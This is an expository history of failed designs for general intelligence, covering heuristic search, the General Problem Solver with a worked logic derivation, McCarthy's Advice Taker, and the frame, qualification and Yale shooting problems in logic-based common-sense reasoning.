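# Designs for general intelligence that did not work, and what AI researchers learned from them

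## What a general-intelligence design is and how one can fail

A general-intelligence design is a proposal for a system that can handle many kinds of problems, including kinds its builders did not prepare it for. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed such designs since the 1950s. Some were running programs, and others were huge stores of hand-written facts, simulations of brain tissue, or equations that no computer can evaluate. Most of them did not produce general intelligence.

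IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* defines a general system as one that carries knowledge from one setting into another and picks up new skills without retraining for each task. A program built for one task does not meet this definition, however good it is. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess.

The aim is much older than its present name. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month summer study for ten people at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four researchers' goals included language, abstraction, problem solving and self-improvement, and they thought one summer might bring a significant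 advance on at least one of these. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, more than a lack of computing power. McCarthy later drafted a lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), in which he contrasted programs for chess or theorem proving with "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human".

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came later still. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and security. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor needed a book title less provocative than "Real AI", and Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the same phrase, as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Melanie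 Mitchell, who traces the phrase's popularity to researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to projects like Deep Blue. These researchers wanted to return to the field's old goal and needed a new name for it.

McCarthy's *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1986, described two symptoms of AI programs' lack of generality. First, a small addition to the idea behind a program often forced a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures. Second, nobody knew how to build a store of common sense that any program could use. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge that speakers assume and seldom state, such as what happens to an object when someone moves it, or how buying and selling work.

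Researchers also had to trade generality against performance. Allen Newell, who helped write several of the first AI programs, says in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) that the early programs each took one hard, well-defined task and showed that a machine could do it. From the mid-1960s, many researchers turned to small made-up puzzles, such as how a monkey can reach some bananas, because these called for everyday reasoning. The puzzles were deliberately easy. But a program that gets the monkey to the bananas may contain a general method or a few well-chosen facts about monkeys and boxes, and the solution alone does not show which.

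### Search and heuristics

Many early designs relied on search. The programmer describes a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted steps, and the program tries sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. A chess game, a proof and a day's errands all fit this description, so search looked like a route to general intelligence.

The trouble is that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the solution, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If ten steps are possible at every point and the solution takes ten steps, there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) sequences. A computer that checks a million of them a second needs just under three hours to check them all. If the solution takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences and the same computer needs about three million years. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine a thousand times as fast gets only three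 steps further in the same time. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues had already noted that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient, and they wanted a theory that would measure how inefficient.

The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that makes a program try some steps before others without guaranteeing success. If the program in the example tries only the three highest-ranked steps at each point, a twenty-step search shrinks to 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion, which take about an hour to search. But if the right step ranks fourth, the program never finds the solution. The growth is also still exponential, so a forty-step problem again takes hundreds of thousands of years.

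Splitting the problem helps more. If a program is given a state halfway to the goal, it can run two ten-step searches, which cover twenty billion sequences in total instead of 10²⁰. But something has to supply the halfway state, and in practice a person often did.

By 1965, Newell writes, it had become clear that the main AI programs all used this one technique, heuristic search. The heuristics chose the next step, judged how promising a new state was, or compared the present state with the goal. Other computer scientists found this odd, because they expected a programmer to analyse a problem fully and then program the best solution. The logician Hao Wang gave them a good example when he wrote a theorem prover that did much better than the Logic Theorist, an early heuristic program by Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Wang argued that programmers should use existing results in mathematical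 logic. The AI researchers answered that they wanted to find out how people solve such problems. Both positions were reasonable, but Wang's success is a reason to be careful about measuring generality by performance, because his program owed its strength to logic that he and other mathematicians had worked out beforehand.

### Representation

Before a program can search for a solution, someone has to write the problem in a form the program can work on, called a representation. For example, a program that stacks toy blocks might use "on(Block1, Block2)" to represent that one block is on another, but have no way to represent that a block is slippery.

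The choice of notation limits what a program can conclude. McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a medical program that inferred from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill. It had many rules about bacteria, yet its notation could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. He then defines a sterile container as one that is sealed and in which all the bacteria are dead. Programs of MYCIN's type can apply this definition only to particular, named bacteria, so they cannot conclude that heating a sealed can will kill all the bacteria inside. More search would not help, because their notation cannot express that idea.

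### Symbols and networks

Two broad approaches recur in the history of these designs. One, symbolic AI, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of a medical rule that links excess bilirubin (a pigment in the blood) to unusual pallor. When a patient is pale, a separate part of the program called the inference engine finds the rule and proposes excess bilirubin as the cause. The rule is stored in one place, where a person can read and correct it.

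A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. In the common form of training, the network produces an answer for an example, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths to reduce the error. What the network learns is spread across all the connections, and Dhar notes that it is hard to assign a meaning to any one of them.

Builders write the knowledge in a symbolic system and choose the examples and the measure of error for a network. For a long time, builders of learning systems also had to translate raw data into features by hand, so that a medical scan became an entry such as "large spots on the liver".

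The two camps had little to do with each other for decades. Researchers who favoured symbols worked mostly in computer science departments on problem solving, while those who favoured networks and other continuous systems worked mostly in electrical engineering on pattern recognition. Newell reports that in 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. He thought theories from the two camps were almost impossible to compare, which probably made it harder for either camp to learn from the other's failures.

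### How a design can fail

A typical AGI project has three layers, in the account given by Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*: a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model of that theory in symbols or mathematics, and an implementation that runs on a computer. Things can go wrong in any layer or on the way from one to the next. The main kinds of failure are these:

- No computer can carry the design out. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, requires unlimited computation.
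- The system works only on problems that people have prepared for it by hand, as with the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s.
- The search grows too fast. The Advice Taker, a plan for reasoning from common sense written in logic, met this obstacle once researchers tried such reasoning with general theorem provers.
- The system starts well and then stops finding anything new, as happened with AM and Eurisko, two programs that searched for new concepts and rules.
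- The system grows without becoming more general. The standard example is Cyc, a vast store of common sense that people entered by hand and that, in Dhar's judgement, did not work as its designers had hoped.
- The builders never finish or test it. Seed AI, a program that was supposed to improve its own code again and again, never got that far.
- Researchers abandon the design, and others later make it work, as with the perceptron, an early neural network.

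One design can fail in several of these ways, and some failures are more informative than others. A proof that AIXI is uncomputable shows that AIXI as defined cannot be built, though some approximation might still be useful. We learn almost nothing about an idea from an unfinished program, because the idea may have been sound and the builders short of money or time. A design's classification can also change over time. Anyone who had drawn up this list in 1975 would have put the perceptron under a different heading. Heuristic search had a similar but milder history. Many researchers had moved on to other methods by the mid-1970s, just when chess programs that examined a million positions per move were becoming highly successful.

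In this report, "did not work" means only that a design, as built and run on the machines its builders had, did not deliver the generality they wanted.

### Why post-mortems are rare

Few of these designs came with a proper account of what went wrong, partly because the goal was loosely defined. According to Temple University, even current AGI projects do not aim at exactly the same thing. If nobody has defined success, researchers can regard a program that solves a dozen puzzles as a first step indefinitely, because there is no point at which it has clearly failed.

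Useful by-products also make it harder to tell whether a design failed. McCarthy considered the General Problem Solver unsuccessful as a general problem solver, but he credited it as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from any particular subject. He himself proposed the Advice Taker in 1958, then spent most of his time on what he regarded as preliminary projects, mainly the programming language LISP. LISP became a standard tool of AI research, and a project that produces something like that can gradually end without anyone having to declare it a failure.

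Researchers also have incentives not to explain their failures. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists the usual reasons why scientists seldom publish negative results: journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and funders prefer good news. The founder of a design also has a reputation to protect. The field's standing probably made candour harder. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) placed AI on the border of crackpottery and admitted that its researchers had been "very defensive" about the charge. None of these arguments about motives includes a count of how many failures went unexplained.

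*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that silence about failures was once rational, because finding the record of a failed attempt took more effort than repeating it, but that large language models have reversed this by making such records easy to search and digest. Repeating a small laboratory experiment may indeed have been easier than finding a record of it, but that is a poor excuse for not reporting a design that took ten years to try. *Position* (2024), which makes the case for publishing negative results in machine learning, suggests that conferences encourage authors to describe what failed on the way to their success. This would miss most general-intelligence designs, which had no success to report.

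Most of the remaining evidence comes from rivals and from people who left the field. *Insiders' Critiques of AI Methods*, a University of Texas at El Paso reading list, consists mostly of former AI researchers' explanations of why they quit. McCarthy judged the General Problem Solver as a rival, since he had based his own work on logic. Newell warned readers of his history that he was a partisan in parts of it. These accounts are still the best available for the early designs, but they need to be read with some allowance for bias.

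### What to ask of each design

McCarthy describes a small experiment in which a researcher named Friedberg represented behaviour as a computer program and had the machine learn by making random changes to the program and testing the result. In principle, this design was fully general, because some program exists for every behaviour a computer is capable of. But the system only learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. Simon later showed that Friedberg's scheme for rewarding successful instructions did worse than discarding every program that was not perfect.

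McCarthy thought the design failed because it had no general way to change its programs, although programs are a general way to represent behaviour. A small, sensible change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in a program's text, so random edits were almost never useful.

For every design, we can therefore ask where its generality was supposed to come from and what its builders supplied themselves. Friedberg expected generality to come from the fact that programs can express anything, and he supplied the tests and the rule for changing the programs. In other designs the builders supplied far more, including the notation, the heuristics and sometimes the intermediate states, so some of the intelligence in the results was theirs.

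## The General Problem Solver: search guided by differences from the goal

Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 as the successor to their Logic Theorist. They wanted a single method that would work on logic, algebra, chess and eventually everyday life, and that would solve problems the way people do.

### From the Logic Theorist to a general method

The Logic Theorist looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. They gave the program the book's axioms and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter, in order. The program proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few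 took 15 to 45 minutes.

The program kept every theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the researchers removed them, it found no proof, and when they put back only Theorem 2.03, it needed fifteen minutes. Part of the program's success therefore came from Whitehead and Russell, who had placed useful theorems before the harder ones. Newell and colleagues thought the program resembled people in this respect, since people also do better with a hint.

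Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This result is weaker than it sounds because they had devised the exhaustive method themselves. Wang soon showed with his theorem prover that a programmer who used more logic could do much better.

The Logic Theorist's heuristics came largely from its designers' introspection and applied only to symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged this in a paper they gave in Paris in June 1959, printed in Computers and Automation (1959). For their next program, GPS, they asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and wrote the program to reproduce what the students said and wrote down.

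Newell, Shaw and Simon split the program in two. The core of GPS deals only with "objects" and "operators". An operator is anything that turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In calculus, the objects are expressions and the operators are the rules for rewriting them. A separate part, the task environment, describes the objects and operators of one subject. They called GPS "general" because of this split, and because the same heuristics could then serve different subjects.

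If the split between the general core and the subject descriptions works, researchers only need to write a new description to add a subject, and any improvement to the core helps with every subject. Newell and colleagues also had a psychological reason for the split. They thought that a person must use similar mental programs to prove a theorem and to choose a chess move, because there could be no theory of human problem solving if every task had its own program.

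### Means-ends analysis

The main method in the core is means-ends analysis, in which the program finds the difference between the current situation and the goal, then looks for something that reduces it. In the Paris paper's example, a parent wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can change. But the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so he looks for a telephone to tell the shop he needs one.

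GPS runs through the same kind of reasoning in five steps:

1. Compare the present object with the goal. If they are identical, stop. Otherwise pick the most important difference, using a ranking that people have supplied.
2. Look up this difference in a table of connections, which lists the operators that affect each kind of difference, and take the first untried one.
3. If the object has the form that the operator requires, apply the operator and produce a new object.
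4. If it does not, set a subgoal of giving it that form, and treat the subgoal like any other problem. Drop the subgoal if the difference it must remove is no easier than the one GPS was already working on, and try the next operator in the table.
5. Compare the new object with the goal and start again.

The method assumes that some differences are harder to remove than others, and that removing a hard one is worthwhile even if an easier one appears in its place. This is often true, but many puzzles are exceptions. In missionaries and cannibals, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. At one point, two people have to come back. A program that judged progress by the number of people on the far bank would reject this move.

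### A logic problem from start to finish

In one of the paper's examples, GPS has to turn the expression L1, R·(¬P → Q), into the goal L0, (Q ∨ P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". In words, GPS starts from "R, and if not P then Q" and has to reach "Q or P, and R".

GPS had twelve rules of logic as operators, and three of them matter here. Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Rule 5 turns A ∨ B into ¬(¬A·¬B). Rule 6 turns A → B into ¬A ∨ B. The table below lists every goal GPS set up, and its second column gives the earlier goal each one served.

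| Goal | Serves | What GPS tried to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Turn L1 into L0 | The two main parts are in the wrong order |
| 2 | 1 | Remove the difference in order | The table of connections gives rule 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Apply rule 1 to L1 | Leads to goal 4 |
| 4 | 3 | Give L1 the form that rule 1 requires | It fits already, which gives L2 = (¬P → Q)·R |
| 5 | 1 | Turn L2 into L0 | The left part has → where L0 has ∨ |
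| 6 | 5 | Remove the difference in connective | The table gives rule 5 first |
| 7 | 6 | Apply rule 5 to the left part of L2 | Leads to goal 8 |
| 8 | 7 | Give the left part the form that rule 5 requires | Rule 5 requires ∨, and the left part has → |
| 9 | 8 | Remove this difference in connective | **Rejected**: no easier than the difference in goal 6 |
| 10 | 6 | Apply rule 6 to the left part of L2 | Leads to goal 11 |
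| 11 | 10 | Give the left part the form that rule 6 requires | It fits already, which gives L3 = (P ∨ Q)·R |
| 12 | 5 | Turn L3 into L0 | P and Q are in the wrong order |
| 13 | 12 | Remove the difference in order | The table gives rule 1 |
| 14 | 13 | Apply rule 1 to the left part of L3 | Leads to goal 15 |
| 15 | 14 | Give the left part the form that rule 1 requires | It fits already, which gives L4 = (Q ∨ P)·R |
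| 16 | 12 | Turn L4 into L0 | They are identical, so GPS has solved the problem |

The solution applies rule 1, then rule 6, then rule 1 again. GPS tried rule 5 because the table recorded only that this rule changes connectives. But rule 5 applies only to expressions that contain an "or", and GPS was still trying to produce an "or". Without the ranking of differences, goal 9 could have sent the program into a loop.

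A later version, GPS-2-2, avoided this detour. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) reports a run on the same problem that used ten goals and rejected none, partly because the program checked whether a rule's main connective matched the expression before setting up a goal to apply the rule.

In the Paris paper, GPS also proves that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1, using 33 goals. A student who has learned to write everything in sines and cosines needs only a few lines. Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that GPS followed this method only "in a cumbersome fashion" and would have to learn such subject-specific heuristics. They also warned that their examples kept mostly to the correct path and did not show how much trial and error GPS needed.

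Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS's builders added a planning method. GPS drops some details from the problem, solves the simpler version, and uses that solution as a plan for the original. In the published example, it ignored connectives and the order of symbols, so (R → ¬P)·(¬R → Q) became (PR)(QR). The first plan failed when GPS tried to carry it out, and the second worked, with 25 goals in all. A plan breaks one long search into several short ones. GPS found the intermediate stages itself, but its builders had chosen which details of logic it could safely ignore.

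### What people supplied

GPS could not start on a subject until someone had written its task environment. For the two subjects in the Paris paper, this meant:

| What people supplied | Symbolic logic | Trigonometry |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (the possible states) | Logical expressions | Algebraic expressions with trigonometric functions |
| Operators | Twelve rules of logic | Nine operators for simplifying, factorising and converting functions |
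| Differences | Six kinds: which variables occur, how often, sign, connective, grouping and order | The same, without grouping and order |
| Link between differences and operators | A table written by hand | A comparison with the result each operator would give |
| Ranking of differences | Which variables occur comes first, order last | The same, but connective ranks above how often variables occur |

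Grouping and order are missing from the trigonometry column because the builders chose a notation that handles both automatically. In logic, GPS had to set up goals to swap P and Q, but in trigonometry it could take the terms of a sum in any order. The builders had therefore removed part of the problem before the program started. They also changed the ranking for trigonometry, which required some knowledge of the subject.

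The general core of Newell's 1963 version was larger than its task-specific parts. It took about 4,700 words of computer memory, compared with about 2,100 for the logic environment and 900 for the missionaries and cannibals environment. But only those two environments were finished in this version, some five years after the project began. Newell wrote that the name expressed an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks, and the fact that the program's organisation was independent of the task "in many respects".

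In 1959 Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped that GPS might manage everyday common-sense thinking, and they cited the nursery-school example as a reason. I think the example is a reason to doubt it. Before GPS could solve the problem, somebody would have to supply the facts that cars change distance, that a car needs a working battery, that repair shops stock batteries and that telephones reach people who are elsewhere. A table of connections for daily life would have to hold a large part of common sense, and GPS had no way of acquiring it.

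### Ernst and Newell's study of generality

George Ernst and Newell examined the range of GPS in their book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They gave a revised version of the program tasks that included the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, simple integration, and the monkey and bananas problem. GPS solved problems of all these kinds, but they were small enough for a patient adult to do on paper. Ernst and Newell were testing breadth and did not try to make the program solve harder problems.

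The main finding from GPS was a conflict between representation and method. A wider range of tasks needs a richer notation, but the methods of GPS depended on a simple one. The conflict is already visible in Newell's 1963 version, where each rule of logic is a pair of forms, one for the expression before the rule is applied and one for the expression after. GPS can match an expression against the first form, find what is missing and set a subgoal to supply it. The builders even thought it would be easy to have GPS work out its own table of connections by comparing the two forms.

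River crossings do not fit this notation conveniently, so GPS-2-2 had a special routine to carry them out and a test for whether the result was allowed. A routine can express almost any action, but GPS cannot inspect its contents as it can inspect a pair of forms, so its methods have less information to use. Friedberg's randomly altered programs were an extreme case of the same problem.

In a 1969 essay on ill-structured problems, Newell drew the broader conclusion that more general methods tend to be less powerful. A method can exploit each extra condition in the statement of a problem, but one that has to work everywhere can assume very few conditions.

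### The predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell had publicly expected much more. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and Simon and Newell (1958) published it as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It made four predictions for the next ten years. The first, as quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless chess officials barred computers from competing. The others were that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would write music of real aesthetic value, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

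A further claim, which set no deadline, was that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions within months. His 1958 *Letter to the Editor* opened with a mock "Principle of Optimism" for aspiring prophets: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958) replied in their own *Letter to the Editor*, where they summarized his charges against them as incorrectness, irresponsibility and sensationalism, and answered each in turn. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used the predictions against the whole field. A computer scientist eventually asked Simon for the reference to the chess prediction. In an email titled *citation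 needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon (1998) advised him to read the entire article to understand why Simon and Newell had made the predictions.

The ten years ended in November 1967 without a computer chess champion. Deep Blue's victory came thirty years later and owed little to GPS. Newell, Shaw and Simon had noted in 1959 that no existing chess program made essential use of subgoals. The prediction about psychology was more accurate, at least for problem solving. Newell and Simon's approach dominated psychological research on the subject for more than three decades, according to Ohlsson's *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012).

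### What survived

Researchers in automated planning reused much of GPS. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS compared the state of the world with the goal, chose an action that would remove a difference, and made that action's preconditions into new subgoals. It described each action by its preconditions, the facts the action makes true and the facts the action makes false. Later planners often replaced the search method but kept this kind of description. They also still relied on people to describe the task, while the program found the steps.

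In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon drew a much larger conclusion, which they called the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols and can create, copy, change and destroy them. According to the hypothesis, such a system has everything that general intelligence requires, and only such a system can be generally intelligent. They added a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search.

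The weaknesses of GPS do not refute the first hypothesis, which is only that some unspecified arrangement of symbols and processes would be intelligent. This lack of detail also makes the hypothesis hard to test. Any digital computer is a physical symbol system, even when running a neural network, so an intelligent network would not clearly count against the hypothesis either.

Newell did not regard GPS as the finished method. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibility that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces this work through to Soar, the cognitive architecture of his last decade.

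Ohlsson concludes that the search for general problem-solving strategies failed, but that the idea of heuristic search remains the core of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems. He calls the theory seriously incomplete because it does not explain where people get their representation of a problem or their strategy for searching it. In the early 1970s, Newell and Simon had urged the field to study that question. In GPS, whoever wrote the task environment had supplied the representation.

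## The Advice Taker: common sense written in logic

McCarthy wanted a program that could take up a new subject without anyone writing a new task environment for it. He proposed one, the Advice Taker, in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. The program would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and decide what to do by deduction. To extend or correct it, a person would only have to give it another fact, and would need to know very little about its code or the facts it already held.

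The Logic Theorist worked on problems in logic, but its heuristics were part of its code. McCarthy wanted the heuristics to be sentences in logic too, so that people could also advise the program on how to search. He said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. He expected the design to be general because logic can express facts about any subject and the rules of deduction are the same for every subject.

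The program would repeatedly choose some premises, deduce their immediate consequences, and obey any consequence that was an instruction. McCarthy thought its intelligence would lie in how it chose the premises, but he left that part for another paper.

### Getting to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a traveller sits at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The premises give the places: the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. Two rules cover travel. Within a "walkable" place, a person can walk from any point to any other, and within a "drivable" place, a person who is in the car can drive. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. The deduction then runs as follows:

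1. The desk and the car are both at home, so the traveller can walk from the desk to the car.
2. Walking there puts the traveller at the car.
3. The home and the airport are both in the county, so a traveller at the car can drive from home to the airport.
4. Driving there puts the traveller at the airport.
5. Walking and then driving therefore leads from the desk to the airport.
6. The traveller wants to be at the airport, so the program concludes "do(go(desk, car, walking))", an instruction to carry out the first step.

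GPS would have needed a table that linked cars to differences in distance. The Advice Taker's design puts the same information in sentences that a program could also use for other purposes.

In the *Discussion of the Paper* that followed, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Some of his objections concerned the example. McCarthy had assumed that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C, which is false if "at" means "right next to". The premises also ignored time, although the right decision depends on when the flight leaves and how fast the car is. The conclusion did not really follow either, because the traveller might do better to take a taxi or cancel the trip.

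Bar-Hillel's main objection was about relevance. A program with millions of facts in memory has to find the dozen or so that matter for the problem at hand. He did not believe that any program could sort all facts into relevant and irrelevant ones for any given problem. He thought this was orders of magnitude harder than proving theorems in elementary logic, and he called the claim to be well on the way to a solution "a gross exaggeration".

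Oliver Selfridge, another AI researcher, criticised McCarthy from the opposite side. He thought a machine would have to work out deductive logic for itself, and that a program should be judged by whether it worked, not by whether it was logically consistent.

McCarthy answered that "at" was only a label for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. He had offered the example as a way to study the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model, but argued that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the simple one and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. The first half of this claim proved right, since the simple examples contained difficulties that neither man had mentioned and that logicians needed decades to deal with.

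### Situations and actions

The airport example has no good way to express that a fact is true now and false later. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) provided a way, the situation calculus, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They divided intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a "heuristic" part, which finds those solutions. The paper dealt only with the epistemological part.

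A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one fully, so the program has only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. Time is also a fluent, which answers one of Bar-Hillel's complaints. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p carries out action a in situation s.

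With this notation, a rule about opening a safe with a key looks like this, where ∧ means "and":

has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, f) ∧ at(p, f, s) → open(f, result(p, opens(f, k), s))

If a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when the person opens it with the key. To plan, a program looks for a sequence of actions that it can prove ends in a situation where the goal holds.

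A person has to know the combination to open a combination safe, so McCarthy and Hayes added an expression for the person's idea of the combination. The plan works if this idea matches the real combination.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes then tried to prove that a person can get into conversation with someone by looking up their number and dialling it. Their premises were that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, that the book lists the other person, and that this person is at home. The proof failed because the premises did not rule out the possibility that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear or sends the other person out of the house.

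They repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number leaves both facts unchanged. But a program needs such a statement, called a frame axiom, for nearly every combination of an action and a fact. A modest world with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts has 100,000 combinations. If each action changes five facts, 500 combinations are changes and the other 99,500 need frame axioms. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

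The problem was especially bad for the Advice Taker. A person who told it about one new action would also have to go through about a thousand facts that the action did not affect. This would require detailed knowledge of the facts already in the program, which McCarthy had hoped to make unnecessary.

Programmers could avoid the problem by handling the effects of actions outside logic. STRIPS changed only the facts listed for each action and left the rest alone. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested a similar method, in which the fluents in a "frame" stay the same unless an action's description mentions them. This works well if the builders know every effect in advance. But in a planner like STRIPS, the assumption that nothing else changes is in the program's code, so people cannot qualify it by telling the program another fact.

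The telephone example has a second difficulty, known as the qualification problem. Dialling the right number leads to a conversation only if the phone system is working, the phone book is correct, nobody has torn out the page and the other person has not fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes could have added a condition to the rule for each possible failure, but they could always think of more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the need for a presumption that an action will succeed once a short list of essential conditions holds.

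### Reasoning by default

People handle both problems by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who usually meets an advisor on Thursdays. The student expects to meet next Thursday until hearing that the advisor will be away.

Ordinary logic is monotonic: adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several researchers devised non-monotonic logics so that a new premise could remove an earlier conclusion. Raymond Reiter's default logic has rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C". McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

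McCarthy tried to solve the frame problem with one general rule: a fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. Circumscription then minimises the abnormalities. If this had worked, the rule would have replaced all 99,500 frame axioms in the example.

Defaults can conflict. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so he was a pacifist by one default and not by the other. Default logic allows either conclusion and does not choose between them. This seems reasonable, since the facts given don't settle the question.

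### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale University, found a case in which the facts do seem to settle the matter and the logics still do not choose. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. The description has four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the fact that the person is alive.
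4. A fact stays true through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to it.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. At least one abnormality is unavoidable. If there were none, the gun would stay loaded during the wait, and then axiom 3 would make the shot abnormal. But there are two ways to get by with only one:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
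|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended story | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive | The wait unloads the gun |

We can reach the second story by assuming that the shot is normal and reasoning backwards. The person then stays alive, so by axiom 3 the gun was not loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded after the first step, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, and by axiom 4 the wait was abnormal.

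Circumscription rules out a story only if another story has some, but not all, of the same abnormalities and no others. These stories have one abnormality each, and the abnormalities are different, so it keeps both stories. It allows only conclusions that hold in every remaining story, so it cannot determine whether the person is alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's default logic, with a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and with a different notation for time.

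In the intended story, the abnormality comes as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic that prefers such stories, and Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that a user could state which abnormalities to minimise first. Both repairs handle the shooting, but a preference for late abnormalities gives odd answers in other cases. If a driver parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Wednesday, the preference implies that the theft happened as late as possible, although it could equally have happened on the first night.

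Hanks and McDermott also had a more basic objection to the repairs. McCarthy had hoped that one simple addition to logic would produce sensible defaults in any subject. With the repairs, people had to work out which conclusions were sensible and then adjust the logic to produce them. Hanks and McDermott wrote that in that case "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", and the logical axiom adds little.

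In January, McCarthy (1986) commented on an early version of their work and admitted that circumscription combined with his existing theories of abnormality did not always do what he wanted. By October his group had two new formalisms that gave the right answer.

### What the later solutions solved

Reiter later found a solution that needs no default reasoning once the axioms are in place. For each changeable fact, he wrote one sentence, called a successor state axiom, that covers everything that can make the fact true or false. In the shooting story, two such sentences are enough:

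- After any action, the gun is loaded if and only if the action was loading it or it was loaded already.
- After any action, the person is alive if and only if the person was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun.

The first sentence implies that the gun is loaded after the loading and still loaded after the wait. The second implies that the person is dead after the shot. The first sentence rules out the unintended story because it does not allow a wait to unload the gun. A world with 1,000 changeable facts needs 1,000 of these sentences, plus the conditions under which each action is possible, instead of nearly 100,000 frame axioms.

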